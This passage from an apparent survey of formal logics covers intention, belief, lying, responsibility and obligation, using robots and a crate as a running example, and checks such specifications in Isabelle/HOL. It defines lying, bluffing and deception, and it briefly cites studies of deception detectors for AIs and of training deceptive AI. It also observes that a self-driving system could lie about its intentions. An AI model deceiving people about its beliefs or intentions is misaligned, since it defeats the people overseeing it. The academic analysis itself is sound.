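The blind robot is easy to program, but it does not fit the rest of the logic. Strong realism implies that as long as b intends to deliver the crate, it believes that delivery is possible. A blindly committed b must keep the intention until it believes it has delivered the crate, so it can never come to believe that the bay is permanently sealed. It must also give up every intention eventually, so at some point it must falsely believe that it has delivered the crate. Rao and Georgeff prove that any blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded. To describe a robot that sees the seal and rams the door anyway, a modeller has to give up strong realism.

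Suppose the single-minded robot b hears only that the bay might be sealed. It now considers possible a world where delivery can't happen, so it no longer believes that delivery is possible. Under strong realism, it must then drop the intention, even though the bay may be open. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, b would keep the persistent goal, because it does not believe that delivery will never happen. That seems the better rule for a robot that could drive to the bay and check.

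A single-minded agent will eventually believe it has succeeded if, until it does, it keeps believing that success is possible. Rao and Georgeff point out that an agent can't enforce this condition, since it depends on the world. They therefore prove a second result for agents that perform only intended actions and do not lose their beliefs about the outcome as they act. Designers can also mix strategies. Agent b might be open-minded about which orders to fill but single-minded about a route once it has chosen one.

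### Commitment as an entry on an agenda

In both theories, whether an agent is committed depends on what it will do in the future, possibly without limit. The KARO framework, which Meyer and colleagues describe, makes commitment part of the agent's present state. It is based on dynamic logic, with added operators for knowledge, belief, desire and ability. Its definitions build on one another:

- An agent can do α with result φ if it knows that it is able to do α, has the opportunity, and could reach φ by doing so.
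- A goal is something the agent desires that is not yet true and that it could reach by some finite sequence of actions.
- An agent has a possible intention to do α with result φ if it can do α with that result and knows that φ is a goal.

KARO also has actions that change the agent's state of mind. "Commit to α" puts α on the agent's agenda, and succeeds only if the agent has a possible intention to do α. "Uncommit" removes α, and the agent is able to do this only when it no longer intends α for any purpose. When b sees the sealed bay, it no longer knows that it can deliver the crate, so the possible intention lapses. The delivery stays on the agenda until b removes it, so a programmer has to include the "uncommit" step.

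This version of persistence is easier to compute because it does not refer to the future. Meyer has also used KARO to define emotions. For instance, an agent is sad if it is still committed to a plan but believes that the steps so far have not had the result it expected.

### Odd cases and repairs

In 1992 Munindar Singh found that Cohen and Levesque's original definitions have some strange consequences. One of their theorems is that an agent's persistent goal will come true if the agent is never wrong when it believes the goal achieved and does not come to believe the goal impossible before dropping it. The theorem does not require the agent to do anything, so a robot could apparently bring about rain by persistently wanting it. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge a similar weakness in some of their own theorems, whose conclusions hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally.

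Another problem is that no agent can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To intend to sound its horn, b must have the persistent goal of having just sounded it, and so must believe that it hasn't. Immediately after the first blast, b believes that it has, so it can't intend a second. The third problem is that b can't work on two jobs at once unless it knows beforehand exactly how it will interleave their steps, because it must believe that it is about to carry out the whole sequence of actions.

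Creel and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of intention. An agent weakly intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it with a certain outcome. It strongly intends the action if it also believes that it is doing it now and that the outcome will follow. Robot b can then sound its horn twice, once to warn whoever is near the door now and once to warn whoever is there a second later. It can also hold many weak intentions without a detailed schedule. Creel and colleagues further assume that agents do not procrastinate, so an agent that keeps a persistent goal and does not find it impossible eventually forms a strong intention. With this assumption, goals no longer come true without action. One drawback is that the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle fulfils his weak intention, though not a strong one.

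Other logicians disagree about how directly an agent must bring about what it intends, and about which actions an intention commits it to. Sadek and Philippe Bretier noted that the original definition excludes cases where b gets the crate delivered by asking a to do it, and proposed requiring only that b's action eventually lead to the result. They also considered a stronger definition, under which an agent is committed to everything it believes would achieve its goal. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin objected that, under this definition, someone who intends to visit Paris during a train strike would be committed to stealing a car.

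A gap remains between all these logics and working software. Rao and Georgeff wrote in *BDI Agents* (1995) that theories of such agents and programs for them had developed "with little or no connection between them". A program stores plans and a queue of events rather than sets of trees, and BDI programming languages need not follow any of the three commitment strategies. Koen Hindriks and colleagues have since made some progress by finding an almost exact match between Cohen and Levesque's logic and an agent programming language called GOAL, but GOAL could not express the persistence of intentions.

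### Intentions as a database of planned actions

Yoav Shoham proposed a view closer to software in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). A planner decides what to do, and a database stores the agent's beliefs and intentions and keeps them consistent. An intention is an action with a time, such as "deliver the crate at time 1". *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) reports that Google bought a scheduling company in 2015 and that Shoham traced the company's success directly to his 2009 paper. This suggests the view is useful for calendars, but it does not support any particular rule for revising beliefs or intentions.

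van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, explain why times matter with a household robot called Bobby. The first version of Bobby drops whatever it is doing whenever someone makes a new request, so it never finishes anything. The second puts off shopping until the last moment, meets a delay, and finds the shop closed. The third keeps a schedule but can't change it, so when cleaning overruns, nobody buys the ingredients for dinner. Commitment to a goal is not enough if the agent handles the timing badly.

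Their logic divides beliefs into two kinds. Strong beliefs do not depend on the agent's plans and include beliefs about which sequences of actions are possible. Weak beliefs are whatever follows from the strong beliefs and the agent's intentions. If b intends to deliver the crate at time 1, it weakly believes that the crate will be in bay 2 at time 2, and can plan to scan it there.

The logic treats preconditions as assumptions. Robot b doesn't have to believe that the bay will be open, but it must not believe that the bay will be closed, so it can plan a delivery to a bay that nobody has unlocked yet. Bratman's own requirement is stricter, because an agent that intends an end must also settle on means to it.

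A database is coherent if the agent weakly believes that it is possible to carry out all its intended actions together. Actions that are possible individually may not be possible together. For example, if b has charge for only one trip, it can deliver to bay 2 at time 1 or to bay 3 at time 2, but not both. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues had earlier shown that a definition of coherence by Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham was too weak.

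When b learns that bay 2 is sealed, it revises its strong beliefs by the AGM postulates. Delivery there is no longer possible, so b drops that intention. It then loses the weak belief that the crate will be in bay 2, so it must also drop its plan to scan the crate there. A new intention, by contrast, can displace old intentions but not strong beliefs. If the planner adds the trip to bay 3, b may have to cancel the trip to bay 2, but it must not conclude that its battery holds more charge than it thought. Van Zee and colleagues give postulates for revising beliefs and intentions together. They also prove a theorem like Grove's that uses rankings to characterise the operations satisfying these postulates.

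Coherence can commit an agent to actions that nobody specified. Suppose b intends deliveries at times 1 and 3, and can make both only by recharging at time 2. The database then implies that b will recharge, which is harmless. But in the example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby intends to buy food and cleaning equipment and doesn't have enough money for both. If the only way to buy both is to rob a bank in between, the database implies that Bobby will rob the bank.

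The side-effect problem does not arise in this form, because b intends the delivery, and the flat battery is only an effect that it weakly believes will follow. But the crate's arrival in bay 2 has the same status, so the database doesn't record which effect was the purpose of the trip. A modeller who needs to know, for example to judge whether b intended some harm, has to add the planner's goals to the model.

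## Defining deception, responsibility and obligation

Suppose robot a moves the crate to bay 2 and then tells robot b that the crate is in bay 1, and b makes a wasted trip. Whether a deceived b, who is responsible for the trip, and whether b ought to have gone depend on what the robots believed, did and intended. Logicians define deception, responsibility and obligation by combining operators for belief, agency and intention, then test each definition against cases that people can judge without it.

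### Lying and its neighbours

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use KD45 for belief and treat intention and communication as basic operators that obey K and D. Write Say_ab p for "a communicates p to b", where p again means that the crate is in bay 1. Robot a lies to b about p if it tells b that p, believes that p is false, and intends b to believe p. Changing the clauses gives other kinds of behaviour:

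| Behaviour | Formula | Robot a's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere statement | Say_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ Intend_a B_b p | it thinks the crate is in bay 1 |
| Lie | Say_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ Intend_a B_b p | it remembers moving the crate |
| Bluff | Say_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p ∧ Intend_a B_b p | it has no idea where the crate is |
| Withholding information | ¬Say_ab ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ Intend_a B_b p | it keeps quiet so that b won't find out |

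Sakama and colleagues call the bluff "intentional bullshit", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk indifferent to the truth. They prove that whenever a tells b something and intends b to believe it, a is sincere, lying or bluffing.

None of these formulas depends on whether p is true. If a third robot has moved the crate without a's knowledge, a's statement that it is in bay 1 is an honest error. A lie can also turn out to be true. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from a Jean-Paul Sartre story in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. By the usual definition the prisoner lied, although he deceived no one about where his comrade was.

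An agent can also mislead with a true statement. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, without mentioning that she went on a date with him last night. Similarly, a could truthfully tell b, "I scanned the crate in bay 1 this morning." This is not a lie, because a believes what it says. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) reports a formula for such half-truths, in which a believes its statement, believes ¬p, intends b to believe p, and expects b to infer p from the statement unless b already believes ¬p.

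Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed. Barry O'Neill's definition, Intend_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p, includes this condition but fails on the original crate story. If a hopes that b will go on believing p but does nothing about it, all three clauses are true, even though b believes p only because it saw the crate there earlier. Heidenreich therefore requires the deceiver to supply evidence that leads to the belief. He also finds that none of the definitions of deception in the review meets every condition philosophers have set.

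To repair the definition, the modeller needs a notion of causing a belief that is weaker than "a sees to it that b believes p", which in stit means that a's choice guarantees the belief. If b could have checked the bay before believing the message, a's choice did not guarantee the belief, so adding the stit condition would mean that a gullible b who didn't check would not count as deceived.

The definition of lying has two hard cases. In the first, a crime boss who knows that one of his men is an informant tells that man, "There are no informants in my organisation." He can't expect the man to believe this, only to believe that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues cover the case with a second kind of lie, in which Intend_a B_b B_a p replaces Intend_a B_b p. In the second case, a frightened witness gives false testimony that nobody will believe or is meant to believe. Many philosophers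 think the witness lies, and some of them drop the intention clause. Jokes and fiction then count as lies too, unless the definition also requires a genuine assertion. Others weaken the clause so that intending to conceal information is enough.

Sakama and colleagues leave out a lie's effect on the hearer. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) models this effect by treating a lie as an action that changes a Kripke model, and it allows a hearer who already believes the opposite to reject the lie.

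All these definitions assume that a has beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead. The definitions also require the modeller to know what a intends. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test for intention, by Ward and colleagues, that uses only the agent's preferences among policies. Suppose a prefers telling b that p to staying silent, but would find silence just as good if b were certain to believe p anyway. Then a intended b to believe p. By this test, an agent cannot intentionally cause what it cannot influence, so a robot that expects the sunrise does not intend it.

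### Who is responsible when the door stays shut

In the earlier example, a door opens only if robots a and b press their buttons at the same moment. Suppose a worker is stuck behind it and neither robot presses. Under one definition, an agent is responsible if its choice guaranteed the outcome, so each robot is responsible, because not pressing was enough to keep the door shut. Under another, an agent is responsible if it could have guaranteed a different outcome, so neither robot is responsible, because neither could have opened the door alone.

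Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, call this second kind counterfactual responsibility. A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no single agent is responsible in this sense. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give a real case with the same structure. In many US states, a prisoner facing execution receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner later proves innocent, each guaranteed the execution, but neither could have prevented it alone.

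Suppose instead that the door belongs to a vault and should stay shut. If both robots press, each is counterfactually responsible, because each could have kept it shut. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it lets each party blame the other.

Making the agents act in turn can close a responsibility gap. If a goes first and presses, b can open the door, so b is responsible if the door stays shut. But if a does not press, the gap remains, since a couldn't rely on b and b can no longer do anything. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team avoids disqualification only if Ann's costume matches Bob's or Charles's. There can be a gap if the three choose independently. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles are both responsible for a failure because each could have matched her, but if she chooses last, only she is responsible.

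Naumov and Tao prove that, when every agent knows what has happened so far, gaps are impossible if and only if every course of events includes a point at which some agent can guarantee either outcome. They call this an elected dictatorship, and the agent with this power can differ from one course of events to another. Such a mechanism has no gaps because, whatever happens, that agent could have guaranteed the opposite. But the result can be uncomfortable. A dean who could decide alone but delegates the decision to a committee is responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members never are.

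This theorem requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, good or bad. Jiang and Naumov count only bad outcomes, so their condition is easier to meet. The vault has no gap in their sense, although neither robot can open it alone. Larger mechanisms are harder to check. When each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a formula defines the bad outcomes, checking that there are no gaps is Π₃-complete. Checking that there is no diffusion is Π₂-complete, as is checking that there are neither gaps nor diffusion. Complexity theorists believe that both classes are harder than NP, and that Π₃ is harder than Π₂.

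Responsibility also depends on knowledge. If Alice holds out a long and a short straw and Bob picks the wrong one, he could have changed the outcome by picking the other. But he didn't know which to pick, so it seems wrong to hold him responsible. Naumov and Tao therefore require that a responsible agent knew how to prevent the outcome. They define this knowledge using uniform strategies. Under this requirement, the class of mechanisms without responsibility gaps lies strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship.

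In 2011 Jan Broersen added knowledge to stit to distinguish grades of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" of criminal law. An agent knowingly causes harm if it knows that its present choice guarantees the harm. It is strictly liable if its choice guarantees the harm, whether or not it knows this. It is reckless if it knowingly risks harm. So if b does not press because it thinks its button is disconnected, b is strictly liable for the door staying shut but did not knowingly keep it shut.

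Robot b is counterfactually responsible for the wasted trip, even though a lied to it, because b knew it could avoid a wasted trip by staying where it was. Most people would blame a. The modeller could excuse b on the grounds that it believed the crate was there and so did not knowingly take a risk. Whether a is responsible depends on how free b was. If b's program always sends it where it believes the crate to be, a could have prevented the trip by telling the truth, but if b could have driven there anyway, a could not have guaranteed that the trip would be avoided.

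The principle behind counterfactual responsibility, that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, is disputed. Frankfurt challenged it in 1969 with cases in which someone acts for their own reasons while another person stands ready to force them if they hesitate. The person who acts seems responsible, even though they could not have done otherwise. Like the principle, deliberative stit implies that they are not responsible, because the outcome was already settled.

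Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid gaps by dividing responsibility into shares. They add the agents' actual choices one at a time and measure how much each raises the probability of the bad outcome, assuming that the remaining agents do their best to prevent it. An agent's share, known as its Shapley value, is the average increase its choice causes over all orders. When neither robot presses, whichever choice comes first raises the probability that the door stays shut from 0 to 1, so each robot's share is 1/2. If a presses and b does not, b's share is 1 and a's is 0.

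In Mu and Najib's example, two cars approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. The shares of responsibility are 0.64 for the car that was better able to stop and 0.24 for the other. They add up to 0.88 because there would have been a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked. Mu and Najib do not offer this as a theory of moral responsibility.

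### What an agent ought to do

John Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic* defines obligation by comparing an agent's choices. Each history has a value, and one choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. When there are finitely many choices, an agent ought to see to it that φ if every undominated choice guarantees φ.

Suppose a history is worth 10 if the worker is freed and 0 otherwise. For a, pressing is better than not pressing if b presses, and no worse if b doesn't, so a ought to press. The same is true of b. If neither presses, neither is counterfactually responsible for the result, but a modeller can still fault both robots because each has violated an obligation.

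Now suppose that pressing alone jams the door, an outcome worth −1. Neither choice dominates the other, so neither robot has an obligation to press. A simpler rule would oblige each robot to do what it does in the best history, which here is to press. Horty rejected that rule because it would also oblige a gambler to bet whenever betting and winning is the best possible outcome. It still seems wrong that a need not press when b is 99% likely to press. Horty replies that the account is for choices where the agent has no probabilities to go on. He also defines obligations for groups, and under that definition a and b ought to press as a group.

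Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", but they disagree about what "can" means. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) formalises ten readings. Seven of them restrict what an agent can be obliged to bring about, and the door example shows how they differ. The last three columns show whether each reading allows agent a to have an obligation with that content.

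| "Ought" implies | Condition on φ | Door opens | Door stays shut | 2 + 2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | ◇φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Ability | ◇cstit_a φ | no | yes | yes |
| Violability | ◇¬φ | yes | yes | no |
| Refrainability | ◇cstit_a ¬cstit_a φ | yes | yes | no |
| Opportunity | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | yes | yes | no |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇cstit_a φ ∧ ◇¬φ | no | yes | no |
| Control | ◇cstit_a φ ∧ ◇cstit_a ¬φ | no | no | no |

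Of the other three readings, one requires only that obligations do not contradict each other, one only that what is obligatory ought to be possible, and one only that the agent ought to be able to bring it about.

Horty's account implies the ability reading, under which an agent can be obligated to see to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Van Berkel and Lyon don't choose between the readings. The control reading is clearly too strict for a safety rule about the vault. Robot a can keep the door shut by itself, but under that reading it could have no obligation to do so, because it cannot open the door by itself.

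### Obligations that depend on a false belief

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) adds conditional norms to KD45. Ought(d | φ) stands for the norm "if φ, then d is obligatory". When the norm is in force and φ is true, d is obligatory. The norm can't be expressed as an ordinary "if … then", because that is true whenever φ is false, so every norm with a false condition would be in force.

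Let d mean "b drives to bay 1", and suppose b falsely believes that the crate is there. The designer can state the norm in two ways:

- Under Ought(d | B_b p), b really does have an obligation to drive to the empty bay, since it believes p.
- Under Ought(d | p), this norm gives b no obligation, since p is false. But if b believes that the norm is in force, it falsely believes that it has one.

Under the belief-based version, b has no obligation to act on facts it doesn't have. But a can give b an obligation by lying to it, and b can avoid one by not looking. The designer can add a norm that b must look before driving. Norms in this logic can require actions such as looking, but not particular beliefs.

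An agent often can't satisfy every norm, so Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and look for the decision that minimises the total weight of violations. In their example, a self-driving car should move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not do so if there is a cyclist on its right (weight 2). The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right violates the norm of weight 2 and staying put violates the norm of weight 1, so the car should stay put, even though moving right would be better if there were no cyclist.

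A false belief can reverse the answer. Suppose b must drive to bay 1 if the crate is there and must not if it isn't, with weight 1 for each norm. If b wrongly believes the crate is there, then according to b's beliefs, driving violates no norm and staying violates a norm of weight 1. Since the crate isn't actually there, the two values are swapped according to the facts.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two perspectives agree if the agent's beliefs about the fixed facts are true and its norms depend only on its own beliefs. If the norms meet this second condition, a program can also translate the problem efficiently into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers. They have not yet implemented the translation.

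### Harm as a means or a side effect

The doctrine of double effect allows some harmful actions if the harm is only a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalise it in a calculus with operators for belief, intention and obligation, and check its clauses with a theorem prover. An action passes if:

- it is not forbidden
- its benefits outweigh its harms by more than a set amount
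- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones
- no bad effect is a means to a good one

To test whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the program removes everything about the people and objects involved in the harm from the model. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means.

They ran two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. The switch would still save the two if that person were removed from the model, so the death is a side effect and the action passes. In the second, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. Without that person, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means and the action fails. The program checked this clause in under half a second in each case. Its verdicts match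 most people's judgments in experiments.

The pushing case fails only on the last clause. The program derives the agent's intention from its obligation to save the two people, so the agent does not intend the death in either version. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention, an agent can intend a side effect that it foresees, so switching the trolley could fail as well. The clause about bad intentions requires only that the program cannot prove one, so a model can also pass it by accidentally leaving out a bad intention.

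Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test for a means is "far from perfect", and that it becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same objects. For example, if an operation cures a patient but leaves a scar, removing the patient from the model also removes the cure, so the test counts the scar as a means to the cure. They also leave out a fifth clause, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Some philosophers object to the doctrine itself, because they think it is sometimes permissible to use a harm as a means. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows this as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

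A designer also can't apply the doctrine by looking only at what a system does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so its action fails the doctrine's test, while the other car's action passes. They conclude that nobody can verify a system whose intentions are hidden. Asking the system what it intends doesn't solve the problem, because it could lie.

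## Proving by machine what a specification implies

After writing down what an agent believes, intends and ought to do, a modeller still has to show that the assumptions are consistent and that the claimed consequences follow from them. A person can check both for the two-world crate model by following the arrows, but people overlook cases when there are a dozen axioms, several agents and nested beliefs. A proof assistant helps because it accepts a proof only after checking every step.

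Most of the examples below use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which "every" and "some" can range over functions and properties as well as individuals. Two tools that come with Isabelle handle much of the search for proofs and models. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to automatic theorem provers. If one finds a proof, Isabelle rebuilds and checks it. Nitpick looks for a finite model of the assumptions, or for one in which the assumptions are true and the conjecture is false. Either search can fail. By Gödel's results, no program can prove every truth of higher-order logic, and Nitpick cannot find a model of a specification that has only infinite models.

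### Shallow and deep embeddings

Isabelle has no belief operator, so the modeller has to embed doxastic logic in HOL. In a shallow embedding, a formula is a function from worlds to truth values. The belief operator takes one such function and produces another:

```
type_synonym σ = "w ⇒ bool"

definition Bel :: "(w ⇒ w ⇒ bool) ⇒ σ ⇒ σ"
  where "Bel R φ ≡ λx. ∀y. R x y ⟶ φ y"
```

Here w is the type of worlds, R is an agent's arrows, and "λx." means "the function that takes x to". So the agent believes φ at x exactly when φ is true at every world y that an arrow from x leads to, as in any Kripke model. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) defines all of basic modal logic in four lines like these. Axiom K and necessitation then follow as theorems.

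In a deep embedding, formulas are data, and a separate function works out whether they are true:

```
datatype fm = Atom string | Neg fm | And fm fm | Bel agent fm

fun true_at where
  "true_at R V x (Atom s)  = V x s"
| "true_at R V x (Neg f)   = (¬ true_at R V x f)"
| "true_at R V x (And f g) = (true_at R V x f ∧ true_at R V x g)"
| "true_at R V x (Bel i f) = (∀y. R i x y ⟶ true_at R V y f)"
```

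The first line defines formulas inductively. An atom is a formula, and putting "not" or "agent i believes" in front of a formula, or joining two formulas with "and", gives another formula. Nothing else is a formula.

The shallow version is better for quick automation because Isabelle replaces the operator with its definition, leaving an ordinary statement about worlds and arrows that existing provers can handle. These provers can also prove some facts about the logic itself, such as that B_a φ → φ is valid for every φ exactly when every world has an arrow for a to itself.

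But a shallow embedding does not record how a formula was written. In HOL, two functions are equal if they always give the same value, so p ∧ q and q ∧ p are the same object. An agent that explicitly believes one would then believe the other, which is wrong for a belief base. The modeller also cannot define which formulas a set of axioms proves, or argue by induction on how formulas are built. Belief bases and completeness theorems therefore need a deep embedding.

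A modeller can use both a deep and a shallow embedding if there is a proof that they agree. In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, Benzmüller (2025) gives one deep and two shallow embeddings of the same modal logic, and Isabelle proves automatically that they match. The heavier shallow embedding passes the worlds, the arrows and the valuation to every formula as arguments. The lighter one, like the definition above, fixes them once, and Benzmüller conjectures that it suits some reasoning tasks better. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends the method to logics with "every" and "some", which a modeller needs to express "b believes that some crate is in bay 1".

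### The crate story in Isabelle

Let "here" be the actual world after the move, when the crate is in bay 2. The modeller assumes that the arrows of both robots are serial, transitive and Euclidean, as KD45 requires, and that four formulas are true at "here":

- ¬p
- B_b p
- B_a (¬p ∧ B_b p)
- B_b B_a p

Now suppose that the modeller copies the rules for b from a file about knowledge and so includes axiom T, which gives every world a b-arrow to itself. A contradiction follows:

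1. Every b-arrow from "here" leads to a world where p is true, because B_b p is true at "here".
2. There is a b-arrow from "here" to "here", by T.
3. So p is true at "here", which contradicts ¬p.

Isabelle writes a contradiction as False. This proof is short enough for an automatic prover to find at once. Anything follows from False, so the modeller could then prove both that b will fetch the crate and that it won't.

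After removing T, the modeller asks Nitpick for a model of the assumptions. One world is not enough, because p is false at "here" and b needs an arrow to a world where p is true. With two worlds, b's only arrow from "here" leads to the other world, since b believes p at "here". The Euclidean and transitive conditions then make b's only arrow from the other world a loop. Robot a believes ¬p at "here" and p at the other world, so its only arrow from each world is a loop. Nitpick can therefore return only one two-world model, apart from the names of the worlds, and it is the one drawn by hand earlier. The existence of this model proves that the assumptions are consistent.

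The modeller can now test consequences. "Robot a believes that b does not believe ¬p" follows from the third formula and axiom D for b. "Robot b believes that a believes that b believes p" is also true in the two-world model, but it does not follow from the assumptions. The smallest countermodel has four worlds:

| World | p | a's arrows | b's arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 ("here") | false | w1 | w2 |
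| w2 | true | w2, w3 | w2 |
| w3 | true | w2, w3 | w4 |
| w4 | false | w4 | w4 |

In this model, b thinks that a is sure of p but unsure whether b believes p. If the story is meant to exclude this, the modeller must add an assumption. Someone who checked only the two-world model would not have noticed that it was missing.

### How a checked proof can mislead

Isabelle guarantees that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions make sense. They may be inconsistent, as with axiom T above, and people can miss this for decades. Gödel left an argument for the existence of God based on a few axioms about "positive properties". According to Benzmüller and colleagues, the prover LEO-II derived a previously unnoticed contradiction from the original axioms. Dana Scott's variant avoids the contradiction, and Nitpick finds a model of its axioms.

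One sign of inconsistency is that Sledgehammer proves both a conjecture and its negation. Another is a proof that doesn't use assumptions it should need, which the modeller can check because Sledgehammer lists the ones it used. The modeller can reduce the risk by preferring definitions to axioms, because a definition only names something HOL can already express. Benzmüller's heavier shallow embedding adds no axioms.

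A theorem can also be vacuous. If the modeller states the crate formulas and axiom T as premises of one theorem, rather than as axioms, False is no longer provable on its own. But the theorem "if all this holds, b fetches the crate" is still worthless, since no world satisfies its premises. The modeller can detect this by negating the conclusion and finding that the theorem is still provable. Leaving out axiom D causes a subtler problem. The four crate formulas then have a one-world model in which b has no arrows, so b believes p only because it believes everything. The assumptions are consistent, but this is not the model the modeller had in mind, so it's worth reading the model Nitpick returns and not just noting that it found one.

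The hardest failure to detect is a formula that doesn't mean what its author intended. Benzmüller and colleagues gave their students a deliberately flawed formalization of this kind, which treats "Carla knows" as a function from truth values to truth values. Any two true sentences have the same truth value, so Isabelle proves that if Carla knows one truth, she knows them all. Making the truth values of sentences depend on possible worlds removes the problem.

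They also use a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, with four sentences that seem consistent and independent of each other: (1) Jones ought to go to his neighbours' aid; (2) if he is going, he ought to let them know beforehand; (3) if he is staying at home, he ought not to let them know; (4) he is staying at home. Let g mean that he goes and t that he lets them know, and let Ought obey K and D. Sentence 1 is Ought g and sentence 4 is ¬g, but in each of sentences 2 and 3, "ought" can apply to the whole conditional or only to its second half.

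| Second sentence | Third sentence | What the machine finds |
|---|---|---|
| Ought (g → t) | ¬g → Ought ¬t | the four sentences are inconsistent |
| Ought (g → t) | Ought (¬g → ¬t) | the third follows from the first |
| g → Ought t | ¬g → Ought ¬t | the second follows from the fourth |
| g → Ought t | Ought (¬g → ¬t) | both of these redundancies |

In the first row, Ought g and Ought (g → t) give Ought t, while ¬g and the third sentence give Ought ¬t, and D rules out having both. In the second row, ¬g → ¬t is true in every world where g is true, so the third sentence adds nothing to the first. None of the four versions is right, so the problem is the logic rather than where the brackets go. The usual solution is to use conditional norms such as Ought(t | g).

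Language models can now write useful first drafts of formalisations. Benzmüller and colleagues pass such drafts to Sledgehammer and Nitpick, which search for a proof of the expected theorem or a countermodel to it. A person still has to judge whether the definitions capture the intended meaning. For example, a draft that wrongly treated "knows" as a function of truth values would still pass every check that relied only on its own definitions.

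### The wise men and public announcements

A standard test for logics of knowledge is the wise men puzzle. A king puts a spot on the forehead of each wise man and tells them that at least one spot is white. In fact, all the spots are white. Each man sees every spot but his own. The king asks them in turn whether they know their own colour, and all say no until the last, who says that his is white. The reasoning is easy with two men. The second knows that his spot is white because, if it were black, the first would have known that his own was white and would not have said no.

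Benzmüller and Reiche (2022), in *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge*, had Isabelle solve the puzzle for four men, a, b, c and d. Their shallow embedding takes about 50 lines. Because a public announcement removes worlds, each formula takes the set of worlds still in play as an extra argument. The knowledge operator looks only at worlds in this set, and an announcement passes on a smaller set. If s_a means "a's spot is white", the theorem is:

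[¬K_a s_a !] [¬K_b s_b !] [¬K_c s_c !] K_d s_d

The assumptions include twelve statements of the form "if x's spot is not white, then y knows this", one for each ordered pair of men. The proof uses only the six in which y answers before x. So d needs to hear the others to reach his answer, but doesn't need to see them.

Nitpick also exposed a mistake during the construction of the embedding. Under the first definition, a formula was valid if it was true at every world with all worlds in play. Nitpick found an example with two worlds in which a valid formula became false after an announcement. The formula was true at both worlds while both were in play, but announcing something true only at the second removed the first, and the formula then failed. The corrected definition requires a formula to be true at every world in every possible set of worlds in play.

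Sledgehammer automatically found proofs of all the standard axioms and rules except the induction axiom for common knowledge and one direction of another axiom. Benzmüller and Reiche suggest assuming these two, and they used Nitpick to confirm that doing so is consistent. For a variant of the puzzle's theorem, an external prover found a proof, but Isabelle ran out of time rebuilding it. Benzmüller and Reiche used a quad-core laptop and don't report how long the successful proofs took. They expect provers written specifically for this logic to be faster.

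When an automatic prover fails to find a proof, adding the right definition can help more than using a faster computer. The logician George Boolos devised a short, valid argument for which the shortest proof of the kind first-order provers look for has more steps than could physically be written down. Benzmüller and colleagues report that once a person adds a single higher-order definition, automatic provers prove the argument valid in milliseconds.

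### Proofs about the logics themselves

A modeller who relies on a list of axioms wants to know that it is sound, meaning that it proves only valid formulas, and complete, meaning that it proves all of them. Deep embeddings allow a machine to check proofs of soundness and completeness.

Gamboa Guzman and Rozier's proof about S4.2 builds on an existing Isabelle library for logics of knowledge. The conditions on arrows already in the library require only that certain arrows exist if others do. Confluence also requires a world where two paths meet, so the completeness proof has to construct one. The library has no belief operator, and adding one would have meant starting almost from scratch, so Gamboa Guzman and Rozier left out belief. They relied instead on Stalnaker's equivalence between B_a φ and ¬K_a ¬K_a φ, which they did not check by machine.

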